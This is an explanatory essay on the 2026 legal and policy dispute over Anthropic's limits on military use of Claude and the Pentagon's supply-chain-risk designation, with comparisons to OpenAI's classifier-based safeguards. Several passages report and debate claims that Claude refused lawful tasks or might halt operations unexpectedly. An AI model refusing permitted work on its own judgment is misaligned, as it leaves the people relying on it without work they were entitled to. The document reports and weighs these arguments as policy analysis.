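OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is meant to give the company more technical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI says it provides its models only through the cloud and runs the safeguards around them, including classifiers it can update. It says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says it will not supply models without safety training. A classifier OpenAI runs could at least alert the company to a forbidden use, whereas Anthropic has no access to Claude Gov's risk scores.

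Unlike Anthropic's account, OpenAI's has not been tested in court. OpenAI published it within days of the deal, so it describes a plan more than a record of results. Independent verification would require OpenAI's software to process classified prompts and its cleared staff to see enough of them to judge an alert. Somebody would also need the authority to act on that alert, possibly over the customer's objection. OpenAI's right to run the classifiers meets the first requirement, but its announcement is vague about the other two.

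OpenAI's argument that a cloud model could not power a fully autonomous weapon is convincing for a drone that must keep working after the enemy jams its radio. It is less convincing for a drone with a reliable connection, which could send images to a model in the cloud and receive a target in return. Relying on the cloud would make such a weapon slower and easier to disrupt, but not impossible. OpenAI would then depend on its classifiers or staff to notice what the requests were for.

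Those staff include cleared engineers who work alongside the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the company was sending engineers to help ensure the models' safety. OpenAI says its researchers will help improve the systems over time, but "in the loop" need not mean that a researcher approves each use. The company's announcement does not specify what the engineers may change.

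An engineer stationed with a customer can generally change only what the customer's permissions allow. With enough access, an engineer at the brigade's headquarters could rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every request, connect or disconnect a data source, or adjust a filter. She might make the ranking show the evidence behind each site, or add a warning wherever trucks could be delivering food. These changes could take less than a day if they needed no new approval. She could not normally improve the model's ability to tell flour deliveries from ammunition deliveries, because that means changing the weights. For a large model, the developer would usually do that elsewhere and send a new version for testing.

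Stationed engineers may be more useful as observers. They can see which tasks a unit gives the model and hear its staff's complaints, which Microsoft and Anthropic both could not. But they are not allowed to share classified details with colleagues who lack clearance, and the customer can end their access. If an engineer learned that the brigade had connected the ranking to armed drones, she might be unable to tell the people at her company who could object, whatever her own legal position.

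Microsoft's experience suggests that local staff do not always keep headquarters informed. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Alon Haimovich, who ran Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left after the parent company investigated the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry. According to The Decoder's summary of the reporting, the central issue was whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The Guardian, as cited by The Decoder, reported that investigators also examined whether Israeli employees felt torn between loyalty to the company and to the military.

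Microsoft has since promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them and to look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. It has also opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. Anonymity might protect an engineer from her manager, but it would not entitle her to put classified facts in the report. She would need to take those to someone at the company with the clearance to hear them and the authority to change the filters or stop the service.

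## What a government may do when a developer refuses

A government that cannot accept a developer's limits can buy a different model, exclude the developer from defence work, or force it to supply the model without the limits. In the United States, each response needs a different legal power. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to exclude Anthropic and to force it to supply its model without the limits, although the company had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

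### Buying elsewhere

The Pentagon needs no special power to stop using a supplier. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard Anthropic's case, wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She ruled for Anthropic but did not order the Pentagon to use Claude.

The government still has to follow purchasing rules and the Constitution. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The lawyer would not answer yes or no, though Lin considered it already settled that it would.

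Switching is harder when the model is built into another company's product. The Pentagon got Claude through integrators, so it would also have to make each of them replace it. Government lawyers argued that this was one reason ordinary purchasing powers were not enough. Lin replied that the Pentagon had not mentioned the problem in its original justification, and that existing rules already restrict contractors from giving work to a debarred company (one formally barred from government contracts). Her reply does not fully answer the argument, because the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and some uses of Claude might qualify. The Pentagon could also ban a particular model in each new contract, which would be slower but would not require it to find that the developer is dangerous.

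### Compelling supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, but Lawfare noted that three days later the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of a designation and a government-wide ban. No court has therefore decided whether the act could have been used this way.

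The Defense Production Act is easiest to apply to something a company already sells. The government can, for example, require a truck manufacturer to fill the army's orders first. Anthropic has never offered Claude without usage terms, so it could argue that the Pentagon was ordering a product that did not exist. The government could answer that the model was the same and only the contract would change. This answer is fairly convincing for Claude Gov, since Anthropic could enforce its military usage policy only by contract. It would be much less convincing if the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to train a model that refused less, because the company's engineers would have to make something new.

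Lin treated the threat as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear Anthropic, since the act is for companies essential to national security. That doesn't quite follow, because a force can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more serious. But an order to supply Claude was an odd proposal from anyone who expected a secretly altered model, because it would not have protected the Pentagon from one.

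The ban that followed also involved some compulsion. President Trump set a six-month phase-out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during it, but he did not name a law that would require the company to keep supplying Claude.

### Two exclusion statutes

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court because a supplier excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

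| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence act for 2011, after concern about attacks through global technology supply chains | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may exclude | The defense secretary | Heads of executive agencies |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
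| What the exclusion covers | Technology for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | A wider range of information technology |
| Less drastic steps | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance, but the Constitution may | Required in advance, except when national security is urgent |
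| Result for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

Neither statute gives the defense secretary power over a contractor's private business. Yet Hegseth announced on 27 February that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this order would have barred a firm that made boots for the army from using Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails. The government later conceded that the order had no statutory basis.

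### San Francisco: no adversary, and a penalty for speech

Lin held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under section 3252. Under Secretary Emil Michael had argued in his memorandum that the company's restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto", which made it a supply chain risk. Lin answered that Congress had written the section for "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Openly insisting on a term does not make a supplier a likely saboteur, and she found nothing else to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

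The Pentagon also skipped steps that the statute and its own regulations require. Hegseth stated that no less drastic measure was available, but nothing in the record or in his letters to congressional committees discussed one. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and completed it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

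Anthropic's First Amendment claim depended on the government's motive. The company had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the penalties, and the government then had to show that it would have imposed them anyway. Lin relied heavily on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

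The government said Anthropic's refusal to accept its contract term would have led to the same result. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had kept its restrictions for two years while the Pentagon praised it and gave it security clearance. She also said that government lawyers now feared Anthropic might alter its model whatever the contract said, so accepting the term would not have removed the supposed risk. The lawyers' stated fear is weaker evidence of what officials thought in February, because the lawyers wrote about it months later.

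Lin also found a breach of due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. The designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, but the company had no chance to respond beforehand. With notice, Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to Claude on military systems. Lin cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That court had held that the government must normally give notice before attaching such a label.

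Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and granted a permanent injunction. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

### Washington: manipulation without a bad motive

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under section 4713. According to the National Law Review, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, even though Anthropic did this openly. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but finding that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

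The statute is about risk, and the majority thought the risk in this case had already materialised. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called manipulation a "certainty", given the company's restrictions. The statutory definition also includes denying the use of a product. According to 24tv.ua's *Суд разрешил Пентагону заблокировать Anthropic из-за ограничений Claude*, the judges thought this could cover a developer that keeps the government from using some of a model's capabilities.

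Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough for the majority that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. The majority did not need to find that the company could interfere with a deployed model, a claim the government had abandoned. The court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. According to Steptoe, it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

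Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. Because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only similar conduct, meaning deliberate subversion or deception. On her reading, a restriction that a supplier discloses and applies in good faith is not a supply chain risk.

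Both readings have support in the text. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", which supports the majority. But if every deliberate change to a product's function is manipulation, that term already covers a supplier that innocently adds an unwanted function, and Congress had little reason to write "maliciously". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* supports the majority on practical grounds, arguing that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. Such a supplier does create that risk, but this does not settle whether Congress meant this statute to address it.

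### Why both rulings can stand

The rulings do not conflict on the meaning of "supply chain risk" because they interpret different statutes. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. A court can accept both conclusions and still find that the company "manipulates" Claude under section 4713. The government needed only one valid designation to keep Claude out of Pentagon work.

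The courts disagree much more about why the government acted. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its advocacy. The Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin saw the continued negotiations as evidence of retaliation, because officials were privately ready to make a deal with a company they were publicly punishing.

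The timing doesn't show whether officials were reacting to Anthropic's refusal of the term or its criticism of the Pentagon, because both came in the same statement on 26 February. Michael's memorandum is better evidence. In it, he objects to the contract terms and then says the company's conduct in the press made the risk worse. Lin also had more to review, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private business, and a contract dispute doesn't explain either well. In principle, officials could have issued those orders to punish speech and the section 4713 exclusion to solve a contract problem. But Hegseth made both formal designations on the same day, in the same dispute, so their motives are hard to separate completely.

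The courts also differed over urgency. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting without notice, because the Pentagon decided when to install any new version of Claude. The Washington majority accepted that the government had to act quickly and thought it fair to hear objections afterwards. The difference is partly explained by section 4713, which allows for urgent cases. But a six-month phase-out fits poorly with an urgent danger.

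They also drew different lessons from Claude's past refusals. The majority relied on a refusal at one agency, apparently the CDC, and on Anthropic's reported objection to a military operation. According to RedState, media reports in the record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Lin saw no sign of sabotage in either episode. A refusal can show that a model is unreliable without showing that its developer is hostile, so this evidence is more relevant to the question under section 4713 than to the one under section 3252.

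Finally, the majority doubted that the designation had harmed Anthropic more than an ordinary contract termination would have, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. Lin gave little weight to similar evidence about revenue, because her preliminary injunction had blocked many of the penalties since March. But her injunction did not cover the exclusion under section 4713, which the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend in April, in an order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's growth is some evidence that it could survive this narrower exclusion, but not that it could have survived everything the government announced in February.

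### The Washington reading applied to ordinary software

Suppose the brigade rents route-planning software, and the contract lets the supplier suspend any customer who has not paid for 90 days. If motive is irrelevant, the supplier appears to meet the definition of a supply chain risk, because it is "any person" and a suspension would deny the brigade a function it needs. The National Law Review gives this example and another, in which a developer can push updates to its software. An update could change how the software works, so the power to send one could count as a power to "manipulate" it.

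Even when the definition is met, the defense secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less drastic measure is reasonably available. The Pentagon has less drastic options in both cases, since it could pay the bill for the route planner and test the updates before installing them. A court that examined these findings closely would probably reject both designations.

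It is uncertain how closely a court would examine whether the government had considered alternatives. The Pentagon already tested each new version of Claude before using it, but this did not protect Anthropic. The majority accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, costly and uncertain. If inconvenience is enough to rule out alternatives, the requirement to consider them gives ordinary suppliers little protection.

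The majority's reasoning could be confined to suppliers that have actually built in a limit the Pentagon rejects. The route planner would then escape designation, because it only has the ability to cut the brigade off, under a term both sides accepted. But even this narrower rule would cover some familiar products, such as a drone whose software prevents take-off near airports. If the army asks the maker to remove that limit and the maker declines, it has deliberately designed the drone not to do something its customer wants, even though it disclosed the limit and most buyers want it. Henderson would see a disagreement about the product, while the majority's reading would allow a designation.

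The rule could also apply to AI developers that accepted an any-lawful-use clause. If trained-in refusals are manipulation, OpenAI's models may fit the definition as well as Claude does, since they also learn to refuse some requests. A defense secretary who is satisfied with OpenAI's terms has no reason to designate it, but the company is safe only while the secretary stays satisfied. Anthropic made this complaint in its petition for rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

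### What contractors must do

An integrator that built the site-ranking model on Claude would now have to replace Claude to keep working for the Pentagon. In March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work. The Washington ruling leaves that exclusion in force but does not ban Claude across the federal government.

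The exclusion applies to a company through its contract. A standard clause forbids the use of excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract", and officials may also modify contracts or ask companies to certify that they don't use Claude. The clause clearly covers a model inside software the company delivers to the brigade, but it is much less clear whether it covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and handles the brigade's invoices along with everyone else's. The National Law Review expects that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products altogether to avoid the question.

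Steptoe adds that by 19 October the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The department had also suggested that contractors could not use Claude on certain systems even for work outside a federal contract, a restriction that may exceed its powers. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, also warns of uncertainty for contractors.

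Cautious contractors can thus bring about part of the boycott that the government conceded it could not order. This had already begun before Lin's first injunction. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. These figures are the company's own forecast, although the government did not rebut them in Lin's court.

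Parts of the government have still used Anthropic's models. Lin cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development, but RedState's account of the case lists it among the uses the company had allowed.

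### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or "en banc" (before all the court's active judges). It argued that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and that Hegseth did not give the notice Congress required. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the law firms' advice to contractors, which treats the definition of manipulation as important well beyond Anthropic.

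Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals don't show how often the court refuses to take such cases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the court appears not to have ruled on the petition by early December 2026. If it refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

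The government also appealed against Lin's March preliminary injunction. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and no decision on it appears to have been published since. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but may not enforce Hegseth's ban on those contractors' other business with Anthropic.

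## Whether developers should be able to set limits on military use

The courts ruled on what the Pentagon may do to a developer that insists on a usage restriction, but they did not have to decide whether developers should have such restrictions.

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and said it had never challenged this. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. They disagree about whether a developer may sell to the armed forces while forbidding some lawful uses, which Thayer calls "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

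The briefs filed in the case are a poor guide to opinion on limits, because a person can oppose the punishment of Anthropic without supporting the limits it set. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a single brief for the government, from Thayer. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, former CIA director Leon Panetta, employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) objects that the Pentagon turned a dispute over commercial terms into a finding about national security, which doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's terms were sensible.

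Opponents of limits mainly cite democratic authority and dependability, while developers and their supporters cite conscience and developers' knowledge of the product.

### Democratic authority

1. Decisions about the use of force belong to officials who answer to the public, either directly or through the president and Congress.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes over part of those decisions.
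3. A supplier does not answer to the public in this way.
4. Suppliers should therefore not forbid lawful uses.

Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters in February 2026 that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write regulations, so it is "not democratic" for a company to add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

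The second premise is the easiest to challenge, because a supplier's terms apply only if an official accepts them. An army that buys a truck unable to cross rivers has decided to do without that ability or get it elsewhere, and the manufacturer has not taken over any military decision. Michael's appeal to Congress is also weaker than he suggests, because he cited no law requiring suppliers to permit every lawful use, and the Pentagon's any-lawful-use rule comes from a department memorandum.

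Whether a limit amounts to a veto depends on when the developer decides and what the commander can still do about it.

| Arrangement | When the developer decides | The commander's options |
|---|---|---|
| The contract forbids a use | Before the force relies on the model | Plan to do that task another way |
| The developer approves exceptions case by case | During the operation | Wait for an answer, do without the model, or break the contract |
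| The developer may object afterwards | After the operation | Go ahead, and deal with the complaint later |

A veto is normally the power to stop a particular decision that someone else has made. Case-by-case approval gives the developer that power, at least on paper, but a prohibition known in advance does not, because the developer never considers the particular operation.

But a vague prohibition can turn into case-by-case approval. Suppose the contract for the brigade's site-ranking model requires "sufficient" human review before an attack. The brigade can't know whether ten seconds per site is enough until it asks the developer, and by then it may be about to strike the depot. If the contract instead required an analyst to open the video behind each nominated site, the brigade could tell for itself whether it had complied.

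The Pentagon's best reply is that the officials bound by a limit may not be the ones who accepted it. Michael took over the department's AI work in August 2025. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of restrictions in agreements first signed under President Biden, including a ban on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. An official who inherits such a ban and needs months to replace the model may see little difference between a prohibition in the contract and a veto by the developer.

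This is a good argument for short contracts and a second supplier, but a weaker one against limits, because new officials always inherit agreements they would not have made and can renegotiate or end many of them. The Trump administration had itself accepted Anthropic's restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, while the company's two prohibitions were in force.

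### A telephone call with ninety seconds to act

Michael's case against the limits relies heavily on his account, given to Pirate Wires, of putting a series of emergency scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a base at night, and only an AI-controlled laser can respond in time. He said Anthropic agreed to an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles are approaching and the base has 90 seconds to act. Michael said Anthropic's representatives replied that this might be an exception too, "but just call me every time something happens".

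The interview gives no date for the exchange, but it may have happened at the 4 December 2025 meeting that Michael described to the district court. Anthropic called his account "patently false", according to a Semafor report that Pirate Wires cites. Michael answered that 20 people in the room could confirm it.

Suppose he is right and the parties had adopted the arrangement. A duty officer sees the missiles with 90 seconds left, spends 20 seconds reaching someone at the company and another 40 explaining the situation. The person who answers then has 30 seconds to decide, without seeing the radar and perhaps without the clearance to hear what it shows. They would almost certainly say yes, so the call would have used two-thirds of the time without changing the decision. If nobody answered, the officer would have to break the contract or let the missiles land.

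Nobody should want this arrangement, and the argument from democratic authority partly explains why. But the example doesn't count against prohibitions in general, because the parties could agree on an exception before any missile appears. By Michael's account, Anthropic had already accepted such an exception for drone swarms. He said the company was also open to automation in Golden Dome, the planned, partly space-based US missile shield. The wording could follow Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised weapons that defend bases.

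Michael had a better objection to negotiating exceptions in advance. He said he could not know every exception for a department of three million people, "nor can I predict the future". A unit will eventually face a case that the negotiated exceptions do not cover.

The Pentagon's own rules have this problem too, and the directive deals with it by letting the deputy secretary decide on urgent waivers. A contract could similarly let a named Pentagon official declare an emergency and inform the developer afterwards. The developer would have to trust officials not to declare emergencies for convenience, but commanders would not have to wait to reach the developer.

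### Dependability

A commander may object to a developer's limits without any view about democracy, simply because equipment has to work. The argument runs as follows:

1. Commanders need tools that will perform any lawful task for which the force has approved them.
2. A developer that objects to some lawful tasks may train its model to refuse them, or may stop supplying it.
3. The commander may discover this only during an operation, when a failure can cost lives.
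4. Armed forces should therefore not depend on models whose developers forbid lawful uses.

The majority in Washington accepted this reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail (quoted in Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

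Michael traced the Pentagon's alarm to the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. He told Pirate Wires that a senior Anthropic executive had afterwards asked someone at Palantir how Claude was used in the raid. He said Anthropic implied that it might withdraw the software or add a safeguard that would stop an operation, and that the Palantir executive who informed the Pentagon was worried about future missions. Anthropic called this account false too, and a spokesperson said the company had raised no concerns with partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Anthropic also had no technical means of accessing a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems.

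The second premise combines two kinds of limit. If the brigade's contract only forbids attacks on sites that no analyst has reviewed, the model is unchanged and still ranks forty sites every morning. The brigade loses nothing unless it wants to attack without review, which it knows it agreed not to do. But if the developer has trained the model to leave out any site near a school, the cell may find out only when a rocket battery is missing from the list. The dependability argument is strong against limits trained into the model but has little to do with limits set by contract.

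Much of the unpredictability would also remain if developers dropped their limits. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply to any large language model, including those whose developers accept every lawful use.

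Defenders of the ruling can answer that deliberate refusals add to this ordinary unpredictability. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform functions "the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary". A developer that objects to two uses today may object to a third next year and train the next version to refuse it. If the developer has promised to support every lawful use, it has at least agreed to treat such a refusal as a fault.

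That answer gives the Pentagon good reason to demand a full list of trained refusals, insist on notice before the list changes and keep a second model ready. It doesn't show that a contract term is dangerous when the term leaves the model unchanged. A dependable model must also be accurate. One that accepts every request but sends a drone after the wrong truck is as undependable for its commander as one that refuses, and a developer may forbid a use because it expects this kind of failure.

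### What the developer knows about its model

Anthropic used this argument mainly about lethal autonomous weapons.

1. Large language models fail in ways that are hard to predict without extensive testing and knowledge of how the developer trained them.
2. The developer usually has more of this knowledge than its customers.
3. If the developer finds a model too unreliable for a use in which mistakes would be grave, nobody should put the model to that use.
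4. The developer should therefore be able to forbid it.

Amodei told CBS News that AI companies "see this technology on the front line", according to Pirate Wires. In a public statement on 26 February, he said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today’s technology can safely and reliably do". The district court recorded that the risk of mistaken or skewed output grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision, as it would in an autonomous weapon.

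In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*, Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the technology "fails in unpredictable ways". She did not see why anyone was upset that Anthropic might have asked how the military was using it, and hoped the company only wanted to help the military use it safely. But she would have understood the anger if Anthropic had told the Pentagon to "play by our rules". Her remarks support consulting the developer more than letting it forbid a use.

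Even if the first three premises are all true, they may justify only a warning. Doctors in the United States may prescribe an approved drug for a condition the manufacturer never tested it for. The manufacturer describes the known risks, and the doctor weighs them against the patient's need. The Pentagon could likewise ask Anthropic to explain where Claude fails and then make its own decision.

A developer may not know enough to set limits on how its model is used. Suppose its tests show that the model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in 2 cases out of 100. If tired human crews make the same mistake in 5 cases out of 100, using the model may save civilian lives. The developer knows the first figure but probably not the second. It also can't know how badly the force needs the target destroyed that day. The decision depends on all this information, and a commander or an approving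 official usually has more of it.

A developer still has reasons to prohibit some uses rather than warn against them. A warning is useful when the developer can describe the failure, such as poor performance in snow. If the developer knows that serious errors occur but not when, the most honest warning it can give is not to rely on the model for that task. A force that took this warning seriously would act as if the use were forbidden.

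A warning may also fail to reach the person who needs it. The developer may give it to the integrator, who puts it in a manual, and a year later an analyst may be working from a ranked list without ever having opened the manual. A contractual ban gives the lawyers and programme managers involved a reason to check how the unit uses the model. Unlike the patient in the drug example, the families living beside the depot have no chance to hear the warning or refuse the risk.

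The Pentagon can accept all of this and still deny that the developer should be able to forbid a use. An independent tester with access to the developer's results could know much of what the developer knows, without a commercial interest in exaggerating or playing down the danger. But the Pentagon's evaluation gives the developer's judgement no formal weight, so that judgement can make a difference mainly through the contract. The argument from knowledge best supports a temporary prohibition, with a published account of the failures and of the test results that would end it.

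Anthropic's warnings about AI can also weaken its case for setting limits on military use. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a think tank aligned with President Trump cited the company's statements about the threats posed by the most advanced models. If those threats are real, they are a reason to be careful about autonomous weapons, but also a reason for the public to want someone other than a private company to have the final say over such models.

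### Conscience and gaps in the law

Better test results would not settle Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, which rests on a different argument:

1. The fact that an act is lawful does not oblige anyone to take part in it.
2. The law may permit serious wrongs, especially where new technology has made something possible that legislators never considered.
3. A developer that supplies a model for a particular use takes part in that use.
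4. A developer may therefore refuse to supply its model for lawful uses that it thinks wrong.

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". He worried that a government could buy publicly available data and use AI to build a picture of "the attitude and loyalties of many or most citizens". Foretek (2026) reports that Panetta, other former national security officials and Catholic theologians asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case. They argued that Anthropic's position conforms with Catholic teaching and strengthens the government's lead in AI. The second claim is about strategy, and a company acting on conscience could hold its position even if that claim were false.

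Michael found the surveillance objection hypocritical. AI companies buy databases and collect text from the internet on a huge scale, he told Pirate Wires, "but I can't do that?" Many people object to how AI companies collect data, but a government can use a person's profile to open an investigation or make an arrest. That gives Anthropic a reason to treat government surveillance differently from its own data collection.

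He also said that domestic surveillance was not the Pentagon's business. If so, the Pentagon should lose little by promising not to do it. The promise would need careful wording, though, because the Pentagon uses commercial data to adapt its AI systems and to learn how people generally behave. A loosely worded ban on analysing Americans' data might also cover that work.

Others doubt that conscience was Anthropic's real reason for refusing. In an April 2026 order excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the D.C. Circuit pointed to evidence that Anthropic had profited from its refusal. Amodei had told employees that the public saw the company as heroes and that it was "#2 in the App store now!" Michael suspected Anthropic of using the dispute to recruit researchers from OpenAI and win customers who dislike Trump. These benefits are a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's account of its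 motives, but they don't show that the limits were wrong. The company also expected the government's penalties to cost it billions of dollars.

Thayer's objection is harder to answer because it grants that a company may act on its conscience. He would say that refusing to take part means declining the business. Anthropic wanted to take part in most of the Pentagon's work, accept the money and write rules for the rest.

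Supporters of developer limits reply that people often refuse part of a job. A surgeon who declines to perform one operation can still be useful to a hospital, as long as the hospital knows in advance. If developers had to choose between supporting every lawful use and supporting none, some would choose none, and the Pentagon would lose their models for translation, logistics and the other work they were happy to support. Partial refusal is fair to the customer if the developer states the limit before the customer comes to depend on the model, and Anthropic had always stated its two limits.

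A company's moral objections may also reflect its employees' views. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in their personal capacities. OpenAI had already accepted a clause allowing any lawful use, and Google accepted one some weeks later. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the penalties would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand how the technology could be misused.

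### When the developer is one of very few

A surgeon's refusal is easy to accept because the hospital can call another surgeon. In February 2026 the Pentagon had no such choice for some of its work, because Claude was the only model of its class authorised for its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop. When a sole supplier forbids a use, the customer can't do that task with a comparable model until it finds a replacement. Until then, the limit has much the same practical effect as a law, although no legislature has voted for it.

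The conscience argument is easiest to defend when refusal has little effect. If five companies offer similar models, one of them can keep out of surveillance without preventing it, but a sole supplier's refusal may prevent it altogether. That makes the supplier's moral choice more important, because the wrong it fears might not happen without its help. It also strengthens the democratic objection, because a few executives are settling a matter of public policy. The same would be true if all five companies agreed to forbid the same use.

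A sole supplier still has the right to refuse, but it has greater obligations to its customer than an ordinary supplier does. It should state its limits early and word them narrowly. If the parties can't agree, it should keep supplying the model for the permitted uses while the customer finds a replacement. Anthropic offered to help move the Pentagon's work to another supplier.

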